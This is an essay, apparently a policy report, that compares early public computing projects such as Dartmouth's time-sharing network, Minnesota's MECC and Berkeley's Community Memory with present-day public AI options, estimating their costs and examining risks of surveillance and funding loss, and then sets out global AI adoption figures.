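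The schools project formally ended in 1970, but the network kept running. Kershner counted about 30 high schools and 20 colleges on it in 1972, when some 9,800 users outside Dartmouth spent about 67,000 hours a year at its terminals, or just under seven hours each. The system ran until 1999, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Time-Sharing Punch Cards* (2014). By then, personal computers had long since taken over most of what students once did on it.

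### Minnesota's school network

Minnesota's network began in the 1965–66 school year, when teachers at University High School in Minneapolis had a teletype installed and connected it to Dartmouth's computer by long-distance call. They then urged nearby schools to do the same. No single district could afford its own computer, since an IBM 360 cost around $2 million. But a 1943 state law allowed local governments to create a joint body with its own budget, and in 1967, 18 districts around Minneapolis and St. Paul used it to set up a shared service called TIES. Rankin (2019), in *How Minnesota Teachers Invented a Proto-Internet More Centered on Community Than Commerce*, reports that these districts had more than 130,000 students and that over 26,000 students used TIES terminals in 1970–71.

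The state created MECC partly to control the cost of several overlapping networks and partly because students in the Twin Cities had far more access than students elsewhere. By 1974–75 its network had about 800 terminals and served 84 percent of the state's public school students. Within two years, three times as many students outside the Twin Cities had access.

"Served" here probably means that a student's school had access, not that the student used a terminal regularly. Minnesota had roughly 900,000 public school students in the mid-1970s, or about 945 for every terminal. If each terminal was busy for 30 hours a week, an equal share was less than two minutes a week per student. Rankin also reports over 5,000 user sessions on a typical day in 1977–78. If that figure covers the whole network, it is little more than one session per student in a school year. Some students must have used the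 terminals often and many others not at all.

Students and teachers wrote much of the software on the network. In 1971 three student teachers in Minneapolis wrote The Oregon Trail for an American history class. Players bought supplies, fell ill, and typed BANG to hunt for food. Users in other districts could load a program saved in the TIES library and improve it. BASIC helped the best programs spread further, because a BASIC game written for one brand of computer usually needed only small changes to run on another.

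MECC moved away from time-sharing because small computers became a better buy. In a 1979 Apple advertisement, Kenneth Brumbaugh, the consortium's manager of user services, said that remote terminals meant "high phone costs" and limited access, while an Apple cost about as much as a terminal. The advertisement was meant to sell computers, but telephone charges had been a problem for time-sharing since the 1960s. Minnesota schools already had hundreds of Apples, most of which still communicated with MECC's mainframe. In 1980 the consortium began adapting its programs for small computers, according to the archival guide *Minnesota Educational Computing Consortium*.

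Unlike a time-sharing company, MECC still had a purpose after its customers bought their own machines, because it could supply them with software, training and repairs. In an early 1980s survey reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota pioneers the use of computers in classrooms*, 63.4 percent of Minnesota schools had a microcomputer, compared with 29.6 percent nationally. The public program probably contributed to that lead. But Control Data, Honeywell and other computer makers employed thousands of people in the state, so its schools might have been ahead without MECC.

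### Community Memory in Berkeley

The founders of Community Memory wanted to help people who couldn't use a computer through a school or employer. In a statement printed in Creative Computing's *Community Memory* (1976), the group wrote that most people believed "computer systems are used on them rather than for them". Its first terminal opened on August 8, 1973, at Leopold's Records, a store founded by the student government of the University of California at Berkeley. The terminal connected to a donated mainframe in San Francisco owned by the nonprofit Resource One.

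The engineer Lee Felsenstein, one of the founders, recalls in his memoir *Community Memory* that the group ordered a telephone line with an Oakland number because calls from it to San Francisco counted as local. The terminal could then stay connected all day for the cost of one local call. Felsenstein muffled the Teletype in a foam-lined cardboard box with two holes for the user's hands.

A user could type any word, and the computer printed the first line of every message filed under it. Reading a whole message or adding a new one took another short command. Musicians used the system to look for work, and a street poet became a regular user. When the organizers asked where to find good bagels, two people named stores, and a third gave the telephone number of a former bagel maker who would teach anyone to make them.

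The group shut this system down around the end of 1974. *Guide to the Community Memory records*, by Computer History Museum archivists Doub, Hayden and Lott (2015), explains that the mainframe was too small for expansion and that the group could not easily copy its equipment elsewhere. The group spent the next decade writing new software, hoping that sales to businesses would pay for the public terminals.

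When Community Memory returned to Berkeley in 1984, its terminals had screens, were free to use, and stood in grocery stores, a Latino cultural center and a department store. Much of the money had come from Felsenstein's shares in a computer company. In *Community Memory Evolves*, Felsenstein credits a $20,000 check from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak with getting the system into use. The terminals closed in 1988, after half the sites were lost when the grocery stores failed financially and the department store objected to a message, citing its legal liability.

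A larger network followed in 1989, funded by a trust that California's utilities regulator had set up. The network officially launched in February 1990 with a party at a laundromat and the slogan "The Communications Revolution is now at your laundromat". In its newsletter, the Community Memory Project (1991) listed ten sites, including four libraries, two laundromats and a senior center, and reported 2,000 users a month. Besides personal messages, the terminals carried job listings, the city council's agenda and a memorial to local people killed in wars. The system closed in 1992 when the state grant ended. Felsenstein was also leaving for another job, and many of the other employees had already left.

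### Sharing out scarce time

Each project had to decide what to do when more people wanted the computer than it could serve. None charged by the minute, as Minitel did, so a slow typist did not pay more than a fast one. They relied on other limits:

| Limit | Where it applied | Who did best | Who did worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short turns at the processor | Dartmouth | People with small programs | People with long calculations |
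| First come, first served | Dartmouth, its schools, and Berkeley | People with free time near a terminal | People who could come only at busy times |
| A fixed number of terminals and telephone connections | Minnesota | Schools with few students per terminal | Large schools, and anyone who called when the lines were full |
| A limit on index words per message | Berkeley, in the 1980s | People searching for something specific | People who wanted every reader to see their message |
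| 25 cents to post a message | Berkeley, from 1989 | Readers, who paid nothing | Frequent writers with little money |

At Dartmouth, each job ran on the processor for up to five seconds at a time. Kemeny said that a job needing a minute of computing would be done within five minutes, and a short one within ten seconds. This worked well because few people needed long runs, and those who did could let them run unattended.

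The shortage of terminals was harder to solve. At Mount Hermon, a Massachusetts boarding school, more than 400 students learned BASIC on one teletype in a single fall term, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Computer in Secondary Education* (1967). Even if the teletype was in use 12 hours a day, six days a week, each student had less than 11 minutes a week. Some boys at Phillips Exeter Academy got up at 4 a.m. to use theirs, which they could do because they lived at the school. Computing was also free for students at rural public schools, but those who took the bus had perhaps a lunch hour to use it.

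In Minnesota, the number of connections to the central computer also limited access. A University of Minnesota system that served dozens of colleges and schools before MECC took over had 76 connections in June 1972, so only 76 callers could use it at once. Adding terminals without adding connections would have given more schools nominal access, but more callers would have gotten a busy signal.

Berkeley's limits were instead a response to teenage boys, who had discovered the terminals in the 1980s and were posting boasts and insults under dozens of index words, so that almost every search turned them up. The organizers first limited the number of index words per message, and later decided to charge for posting.

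Sources disagree about whether Community Memory's users ever paid. Felsenstein's *Reflections on the End of Community Memory* says the project installed coin boxes but never turned them on. The group's 1991 newsletter, however, mentions "our 25 cent message fee" and discusses ways to give regular users free messages. *Ambivalent Memories of Virtual Community* (Williamson, 2010), by a programmer who worked there at the time, also describes people paying a quarter. The group almost certainly did charge, because the newsletter dates from the period and Williamson's account supports it, while Felsenstein was recalling events decades later.

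According to Williamson, the quarters from even the busiest terminal barely covered the cost of its telephone line. If a line cost $20 a month, that would have been about 80 messages. The charge was meant to make people think before posting, and it reduced the abuse without ending it. Williamson thought it also discouraged some people who had something to say.

By then, computer time in Berkeley was no longer very scarce. Two thousand people a month used the ten terminals, about seven a day at each, and the newsletter announced a plan to double use within a year. The fee protected the time of people reading the messages rather than computer time.

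### Who used the terminals

Of the schools on Dartmouth's network in the fall of 1967, nine had connected before the federal grant, and seven of those were private boarding schools, including Exeter, Andover and St. Paul's. Of the 11 schools that joined with the grant, nine were public high schools, and another, St. Johnsbury Academy, served as the high school for its town. (Rankin counts 18 schools in the project, while the magazine's list has 20.) Free computing thus went mostly to well-off schools until the grant also paid for the connection. The grant clearly changed the mix of schools, although some public schools might have joined later without it.

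It probably also brought in more girls. Exeter, Andover, St. Paul's, Mount Hermon and Dartmouth itself admitted only male students at the time. *Tech-Bro Culture Was Written in the Code* (Patten, 2018) introduces an article in which Rankin traces today's macho technology culture to the young men who programmed and ran Dartmouth's system. Football was one of the most popular games on the system. Several members of the class of 1968 told Rankin about using the computer to impress girlfriends, one of them with a huge printout that read "HEY GIRL I MISS YOU". Datamation's *Dartmouth's Time-Sharing System Captures College, Creates Confidence* (1971) recommended the computer center as a "great place to take a date on a football weekend".

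These stories are good evidence that men set the tone at Dartmouth and that women often appeared there as visitors, but weaker evidence that Dartmouth shaped the whole industry's culture, because men ran most other computer centers too. Women also used the network themselves. David Ziegler, another member of the class of 1968, recalled flirting over it with his future wife while she was at Mount Holyoke, a women's college in Massachusetts. In Minnesota, where the network served ordinary public schools, girls had terminals in their own buildings, and a mathematics teacher named Linda Borry led an experiment in composing music by computer. Minnesota's usage totals do not separate girls from boys, so they don't show whether girls got an equal share of those two minutes a week.

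Community Memory is the only one of these projects that tried to reach adults with no connection to a school or college. Its flyers promised access for people who did not own "terminals and modems", and its newsletter mentioned homeless people, seniors and people with low incomes. But users did not register and could sign any name, which protected their privacy and made it impossible to check who they were. Felsenstein acknowledges that the group could not tell which users were men and which were women. The figure of 2,000 people a month may count some people more than once, and even if it does not, it was only about 2 percent of Berkeley's population.

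Williamson describes the project's staff as overwhelmingly white and doubts that they could speak for other communities. The choice of sites partly offset this. Chilean exiles had founded the cultural center, and later terminals went to a neighborhood development group in South Berkeley and to the public libraries. Still, people had to be able to read and type to use any of the terminals. One regular user thought the main obstacle to wider use was "a basic fear of computers".

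### Distance, help and control

The clearest evidence of how distance affected use comes from early 1974, when Community Memory closed its terminal at Leopold's and opened one a few blocks away, in a store in downtown Berkeley. Felsenstein recalls that musicians' messages fell off dramatically because the musicians did not follow the terminal. But the old terminal had stood next to a bulletin board they already used, and moving away from it may have mattered more than the distance.

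For schools, as for small businesses, distance mattered mainly because it raised the telephone bill. At 20 cents a minute, an hour's call to Dartmouth would have cost $12, six times the estimated $2 for the computer. Dartmouth reduced this cost by having nine Boston-area institutions share three lines, much as Baran had wanted small businesses to do. Minnesota's districts reduced it by sharing a nearby computer.

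Most people also did not know what to do with a terminal by itself. At Leopold's, someone sat beside the machine and asked passersby whether they would like to use an electronic bulletin board. Community Signal's *Lessons from Community Memory, the First Publicly Available Social Media System* describes this person as promoter, technical support and bodyguard. Felsenstein expected hostility or fear but met it only once, and people more often responded, "Oh—can I use it?"

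Staffing each of the ten terminals in 1990 for 40 hours a week would have cost about $208,000 a year at $10 an hour, the wage that Williamson says the staff earned in 1988. The group instead held workshops and took a portable terminal named Rover to the offices of community organizations. Schools had an advantage because teachers were already in the building. Dartmouth required students to learn BASIC, and MECC trained teachers.

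None of the projects tested how much difference this help made. The organizers could have compared similar terminals with and without an attendant, but they wanted to attract users and had no reason to leave some of them without help. The number of people who came to Leopold's also reflects the novelty of the machine and its location in a student neighborhood, where many people had time to try it.

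Users had some control over these systems, though some had more than others. TIES belonged to the school districts, whose officials could decide together what to buy. Dartmouth's undergraduates wrote much of the software, but a connected high school had to accept the college's choices. Community Memory began as a collective in which members could argue over almost every decision. Williamson found this frustrating at times but missed it after January 1991, when a board of directors and paid staff took charge.

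Williamson blamed the change partly on the search for grants. Donors liked to see public agencies on the system, so the staff spent time adding material such as city council agendas, some of which were read by perhaps one person a month. Users' most common searches in 1987, however, included sex, love, jokes, housing and cars. A funder could reasonably pay for the agendas, since a democracy may benefit from having them available even if few people read them. But a system that gives the most space to its sponsors' priorities may lose the people it was supposed to attract.

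It is harder to say what users gained. Kurtz applied for the 1967 schools grant partly because nobody had examined the results of putting computers in secondary schools. Felsenstein admits that Community Memory had no plan for measuring its effectiveness, and that nobody went back to ask the former bagel maker whether anyone had come for a lesson. In *Instructional Computing In Schools*, Ahl (1977) discussed a survey projecting that every US secondary school would have computer access by 1984, and asked, "But what kind of access?" Terminal hours and user counts do not show what kind of access people had, and most of these figures come from the people who ran the projects.

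The projects also do not establish what people would have paid. A college, school district, foundation or wealthy engineer covered most of the cost for almost every user, and the sites were places where someone already wanted a computer. The results cannot be generalized to a whole country, because not every town had someone like Kemeny or Felsenstein.

Dartmouth's consortium of colleges and Community Memory suggest what can happen when a grant runs out. Federal support for the consortium ended in June 1970, when it had 13 members and about 2,300 users. The following year, 29 colleges and more than 3,000 students used the system. Many of these colleges evidently had the budgets and staff to take over the cost. Community Memory's users had no such institution to support them, and the service ended when its grant ran out.

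By about 1990 many people in Berkeley owned computers and wanted to reach Community Memory from home, and they might have paid for it. The 1991 newsletter promised them a connection that year, and the staff developed the software. Felsenstein resisted, fearing that people with their own equipment would gain an advantage and that the walk-up terminals would lose their users. The fear was reasonable, because a service that depends on fees tends to put paying users first, but the group had no other money to keep the terminals open.

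## Can a public option offer frontier AI?

Anyone in Berkeley could walk up to a Community Memory terminal and use it. Much of what people now call public AI gives most citizens nothing to use, because the name covers four quite different arrangements:

| Arrangement | What a citizen gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing for researchers | Discoveries, and perhaps later products, from universities | An account on the machine |
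| A publicly trained model | A model to download, inspect and adapt | A computer to run it on |
| A public service that runs open-weight models | A chatbot or an API, free or cheap | Control over how the developer trained the model |
| Public ownership of shares in AI companies | A payment, and an indirect vote on company decisions | Access to any model |

A public option needs a model and a public body willing to run it for anyone who wants to use it. Computing for researchers and shares in companies can support such a service but cannot replace it.

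### Computing for researchers

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers time on computers they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with partners that included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and thousands of "innovators and students".

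In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a permanent operations center with a partner in Texas. That is $7 million a year for a national portal, training and user support. Federal agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners supply the computing, so the award is a poor measure of NAIRR's capacity. Researchers depend partly on what the private partners choose to contribute. Sitaraman's *Public Options* includes "corporate dependency" among the trade-offs governments face with public AI.

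New York owns more of its equipment. Its Empire AI consortium has ten member universities and research institutions and more than $500 million in public and private backing. Up to $340 million of that is state capital funding, the Central New York Business Journal reported. The first machine, Alpha, had 96 processors, according to Empire Report New York's *Empire AI is Essential Lifeline for Academic Research*. The second, the $40 million Beta, came fully online in August 2026 with 11 times Alpha's training capacity. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) reports that Alpha supported more than 130 projects and that over 300 were waiting for Beta. If 300 projects shared Beta equally, each would have the equivalent of three or four of Alpha's processors. That is useful for studying medical scans or climate data, but it is a tiny fraction of what a company uses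 to train a frontier model. The consortium expects to finish a much larger permanent site, Gamma, by the end of 2027.

CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, had no capacity and no users in late 2026 because the legislature had not yet funded it. A law signed in September 2025 provided for the cluster, but it cannot operate without that funding. A state consortium must first recommend how to fund, govern and use it. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for those recommendations.

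### A model from Swiss universities

Apertus, a language model from two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), is the best-developed example of a publicly trained model. The team released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Unlike most open-weight developers, the team also published the training data and code. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that public funding covered more than 10 million GPU-hours on the Alps supercomputer, including research on other models. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the graphics processors that train and run most AI models.

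Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year, but downloads are a weak measure of use because one developer's software may fetch the same model repeatedly. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more useful figures from the project's community lead, who knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative versions. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with Apertus, and a Basel news outlet runs it on local machines to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

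An updated version, Apertus 1.5, followed in July 2026 and can also read images. At the same time, CSCS started a service that runs the model for Swiss academics (CSCS, 2026). Other Swiss residents have to use Apertus elsewhere.

### A free chatbot on borrowed machines

One option is the Public AI Inference Utility, a website and API that run models built by public institutions. When someone types a question into its chat page, a system looks for available capacity among computers in several countries, and one of them runs the model and returns the answer. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) compares the service to water or electricity and explains that national supercomputing centers are not set up to serve the public around the clock.

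Public AI reported in September 2025 that the service had more than 15,000 users in its first week. For the launch, it allocated more than 115,000 GPU-hours across 20 groups of machines, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). The service was still operating in 2026, when it added Apertus 1.5 and a smaller version that people could use without logging in.

Public AI is a nonprofit project, not a government agency. Its *About us* lists Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as funders, and donated computing and advertising subsidies help keep it free. The project shows that a small organization can offer a public model to anyone with an internet connection, but not that a government would do this well or that the service could survive without donations.

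### Shares in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would instead impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, a company would owe the tax if its AI business took in more than $200 million. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

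*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, puts the fund's initial value at about $7 trillion. An annual payment of 5 percent would come to $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million Americans. But a company that reinvests its profits may pay no dividend, and the fund would then have to sell shares to raise the cash. If share prices halved, so would the payment. The senator's office says the companies, not the government, would bear such losses. The Treasury would have put in no money, but people who relied on the payment would still lose half of it.

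AI executives have also suggested giving the public a stake. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI's Sam Altman floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5 percent of their equity to US public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). At the valuations behind the Sanders estimate, a 5 percent stake in the same companies would be worth $700 billion and pay each American about $103 a year.

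Some public bodies already hold shares. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reports that several large pension plans for public employees stood to gain from Anthropic's stock-market listing. Their members benefit, but the plans don't give anyone access to Claude or a say in its terms.

### Why have a public option at all?

The legal case for a public option starts from market concentration. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that a few companies dominate several layers of the AI industry. They see public options as one of several tools that can help competition and reduce inequality.

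In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier propose a public option, with models that public institutions would build and run under democratic control. Private companies could still sell AI, but they would have to match or beat this "competitive baseline" to win business. For instance, if the public service kept no record of conversations, a company that trained on its customers' conversations would have to offer something good enough to make up for it.

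This works only if customers consider the public service a real alternative. A student who wants help with an essay may find a slightly weaker model adequate, so the price and terms of the public service limit what a company can charge that student. They don't limit what it can charge a programmer whose work requires a frontier model.

A public service could also promise to keep models available. Companies withdraw old models when newer ones make better use of their chips. Windsurf had less than a week's warning before it lost direct access to Claude. A public agency could commit to running a particular version for ten years, which would matter to a court or hospital that has spent months testing it. If the model's weights were open, the court or hospital could keep using it even if the agency broke its promise.

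Finally, voters can remove the officials who run a public service. Schneier and Sanders write in *How to build AI for democracy* (2025) that public bodies can become corrupt too, but "at least offer electoral means of public control". Elections are an imprecise way to correct a chatbot, though, because few people will choose a governor by how well the state's model answers questions. Published rules, independent audits and a right to appeal would give the public more control from day to day.

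### What a frontier model would cost

Suppose that the final training run of a frontier model costs $1 billion, and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. Suppose also that a GPU-hour costs $2. Public budgets then compare with one training run as follows:

| Public money | Amount | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations center, one year | $7 million | 0.7% |
| Apertus and related research, computing only | $20 million | 2% |
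| Empire AI's Beta machine | $40 million | 4% |
| All of Empire AI's backing | $500 million | 50% |

At $2 each, $1 billion buys 500 million GPU-hours. Alpha's 96 processors could supply about 840,000 hours a year if they never stopped, and Beta can do 11 times as much work. If the $2 price is for processors like Alpha's, Beta would take about 54 years to complete the frontier run, with no time left for other researchers. It could do all the computing behind Apertus in about 13 months. A single state can therefore afford a public model like Apertus, but not a frontier model on its present budget.

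The US government could easily find $1 billion, which is far less than 1 percent of what it spends in a year. But it would have to find the money again each time the model needed replacing. If that happened every six months, training alone would cost $2 billion a year, nearly 300 times the annual award for NAIRR's operations center. The government would also have to recruit people whom the leading companies pay extremely well, and it might still end up with a mediocre model.

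### What it would cost to serve a million people

Running an existing open-weight model is much cheaper. For a basic service, assume that:

- one million people each send ten requests a day
- each request uses 1,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes
- one processor handles an average of 1,000 tokens a second when busy
- the service rents three times the capacity it needs on average, so that it can cope with busy hours
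- a GPU-hour costs $2
- staff, security and support cost $10 million a year

The million users need 10 billion tokens a day. A busy GPU handles 3.6 million an hour, so the work takes about 2,800 GPU-hours. With the spare capacity, the service rents about 8,300 GPU-hours a day, or 347 GPUs around the clock, for $6.1 million a year. The other $10 million brings the total to about $16 million, or $16 a person.

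Heavier use changes this result more than anything else. An AI agent that writes and tests a program may read the same files many times and use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one job.

| Tokens per person per day | Processors | Computing per year | Total per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 347 | $6.1 million | $16 |
| 100,000 | 3,470 | $61 million | $71 |
| 1,000,000 | 34,700 | $608 million | $618 |

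The largest open models also need more computation per token. If a processor could handle only 250 tokens a second, the basic service would cost $34 a person instead of $16. Even so, a public body could give a million people basic access for a small fraction of the cost of one training run. It could not afford to give everyone an agent that works all day, so it would have to limit use, as Dartmouth and Minnesota did with their terminals.

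Public AI's launch allocation of 115,000 GPU-hours was much smaller than this. At the rate assumed for the basic service, it would last 15,000 people about two and a half years, but a million people only two weeks.

A paid competitor that charged, say, $20 a month would collect $240 a year from a customer whose basic use costs a public body $16. Not all of the difference would be profit, because the company also has to recover its training costs. But the comparison could still help a regulator judge private prices, much as public electricity was meant to provide a yardstick for private rates. Donated computers would undermine the comparison, because a price of zero does not reflect what the service costs to run.

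### Will the public model always be behind?

The head of language processing at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best US models at launch. Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap, but in the Apertus team's own tests the large model still performs well below open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions and found that its answers still did not stick closely enough to the sources. Liip has not used it for clients.

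Part of the gap is deliberate. The Apertus team trains only on data that it can publish and that meets copyright rules, while commercial developers can use much more. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". A better-funded public model might catch up in some areas, but it would still have to choose between using the best data and showing the public what it used.

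A model that is behind on average can still be as good or better at some tasks. About 40 percent of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10 percent for current models generally. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation among Switzerland's four national languages. A public developer can reasonably concentrate on work like this, which matters to residents and may not interest a global company.

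The objection applies less to a service that runs open-weight models, because the service can replace a weak model with a stronger one from another developer. The best open models trail the leading models by some months rather than two years. However, many of the strongest are Chinese, and a government may be unwilling to offer one under its own name. It could instead run a model such as Amazon's Ergo and accept a larger gap.

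Researchers with public computing can likewise choose whichever open model suits their work. Public shareholding avoids the problem because the public would own part of the companies at the frontier, but people would still have to buy access.

### Could the government steer answers or watch users?

In the 1960s, the fear that the state would hold a great deal of private information in one place helped defeat the National Data Center. A public chatbot raises the same fear, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and political opinions. Officials who ran the service might be able to read these conversations, and could also influence what the model told people about the government.

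The operator could do this without retraining the model by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that most chatbots receive and users do not normally see. Public AI has separate system prompts for Switzerland and Singapore and invites each community to decide what its prompt should contain. A ministry could use the same feature to tell the model to avoid an embarrassing subject. Publishing the prompt and every change to it would make such an instruction much harder to hide.

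Public AI does not share conversations or use them for training by default, and users can delete theirs, but a later operator could reverse these policies. Keeping little information about users protects their privacy more strongly. Public AI announced in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that people can use the smaller version of Apertus 1.5 without an account, although an operator could still record the internet addresses that requests came from.

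Schneier and Sanders share some of this distrust. Their essay *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* rejects relying on the federal government to run such a tool and argues for the states, which they consider closer to the people. They would have the federal government help fund the work. Several state services would make it harder for one administration to control what everyone reads, but each state would have to pay for its own staff and security. At the $10 million a year assumed above, 50 services would spend $500 million a year on staff and security alone.

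A published model that people run on their own machines offers the best protection against government surveillance and influence. When the Basel journalists search parliamentary records with Apertus, no ministry receives their questions. Officials could still have influenced the training, but outsiders can inspect the data and code for signs of this. Public computing for researchers poses less risk of surveillance to the general public because most people never use it, but officials could favor research topics they like.

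Public shareholding does worst, because it could give political appointees influence over the private models that most people use. Under the Sanders bill, a commission would vote the public's shares to block decisions that "hurt the American people", which different administrations would interpret very differently. The President would nominate the commission's seven members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This would limit one party's control, but the decisions would still be political.

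Public ownership could also bias the government toward the companies. If the public owned half of an AI company, a strict safety rule that cut the company's value by $100 billion would cost the fund $50 billion. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who argues that a government with such a stake cannot regulate the company neutrally. Sanders and Schneier similarly think that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its action on climate change. They would rather tax AI companies' energy use and build public models separately.

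### What happens when the money stops?

NAIRR has already come close to this. Government Executive (2026) reported that NSF had set the pilot to expire in January 2026 and announced the permanent operations center only in September. The new award lasts five years, which is long enough to train staff but not to guarantee a hospital or school system ten years of service. An amendment to H.R. 2385 that was before the House Science Committee in June 2026 would write NAIRR's duties into law, including annual public reports on its performance (House Science Committee, 2026). A legal duty makes a program harder to drop quietly but, as CalCompute's first year showed, does not fund it.

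Empire AI is safer in the short run because New York has already bought the equipment. A legislature that cut the budget next year could not take back the $40 million it had spent on Beta. But if the machine is useful for five years, the consortium will need about $8 million a year to replace it, plus money for electricity and staff.

A service that depends on donations is the most likely to lose the money or equipment it runs on. Community Memory closed its terminals when its grant ended, and Public AI could lose much of its capacity if a few partners took back their processors. France instead paid for much of Minitel out of telephone bills, which gave the system a dependable income as long as the state controlled the telephone network.

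If Switzerland stopped funding Apertus, by contrast, everyone who had downloaded it could keep using it. But the model would fall further behind the frontier, and within a few years it might be useful for little besides translation.

An endowment could protect a public service from annual budgets. At a payout of 5 percent, an endowment of about $320 million would fund the basic service for a million people. That is less than New York State has committed in capital funding to Empire AI. Funding one $1 billion training run a year would take an endowment of $20 billion. A public fund of AI shares could supply either sum, even at Altman's 5 percent. The service would then depend on the share prices of the companies it was supposed to compete with, unless the fund sold the shares and invested the money elsewhere.

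<!-- Note to the editor: the section leaves out Schneier and Sanders's November 2026 plan. The researcher's note on S18 says a tool refused the original and barred seeking other copies, and asks you to confirm that this copy may be used; no confirmation was given. Their June 2026 essay (S3) carries the argument instead. -->

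## Who is left out of frontier AI?

A public chatbot that costs $16 a person each year is useless to someone with no internet connection. People also need a provider willing to serve their country, a price they can afford, a model that works well in their language, and enough skill to use it. Even with all of these, they may get a much weaker model than the developer sells to others.

### Who uses AI

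The broadest count comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft bases the estimate on its own anonymized usage records, adjusted for internet access, population and its market share. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), Microsoft's report on the second quarter of 2026 covers 147 economies and puts worldwide use at 18.8 percent.

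The national figures below come from two news reports on the same release, a Thai one by InfoQuest (2026) and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Economy | Share of people aged 15–64 who used AI, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| France | 49.6% |
| United Kingdom | 43.7% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
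| Japan | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 13.4% |

The United States ranks only 21st, although its companies make the strongest models and give away basic versions of them. Many people who could use AI evidently don't, and some may not want to.

Microsoft also compares the Global North, meaning the richer industrial countries, with the Global South, which includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

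| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft emphasizes, but use grew by about a quarter in both over roughly a year, so the ratio hardly changed. At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's present level in a little under three years. These averages also imply that about two-thirds of the world's AI users already live in the South, because so many more people live there.

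AI use also varies with education within countries. In a Pew Research Center survey of just over 5,000 American adults in early 2025, about half of those with a college degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school.

Among occupations, programming shows the clearest sign of heavy use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that on GitHub, its site for sharing code, proposed changes linked to AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. A few enthusiasts can produce many of these changes, so the count doesn't show how many people use agents. Microsoft's national figures do count people, but they count someone who asks a free chatbot one question the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. Inequality in the use of frontier models is therefore probably greater than the table suggests.

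### Connection and skill

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76 percent of the world's population uses the internet and that 2 billion people do not (ITU, 2026). The share of people online is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. It is 82 percent in cities and 63 percent in rural areas. Women are somewhat less likely than men to be online.

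Most people who are offline live within reach of a network. Only about 3 percent of the world's population lacks a 3G or better signal, while another 21 percent, or roughly 1.7 billion people, have one but don't use the internet. New towers would do little for this larger group, who may need a cheaper data plan, a phone, or a reason to go online.

A slow connection is good enough for a text chatbot. The average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries carries 3.4 gigabytes a month, enough for 34,000 exchanges if each question and its answer use 100 kilobytes. Video calls with a model, or an agent that works on large files, need far more data. The debate in the United States is about the faster service that suits these uses. Ramzanali told senators that fiber passes only 60 percent of American homes and that people need good broadband to benefit from AI. But cable and mobile networks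 can also carry a chatbot's answers, so the other 40 percent of homes are not cut off from AI.

Microsoft's first-quarter report makes it possible to estimate how much of the gap between North and South comes from connection.

| Share of the population with | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Internet access and basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
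| AI use | 27.5% | 15.4% |

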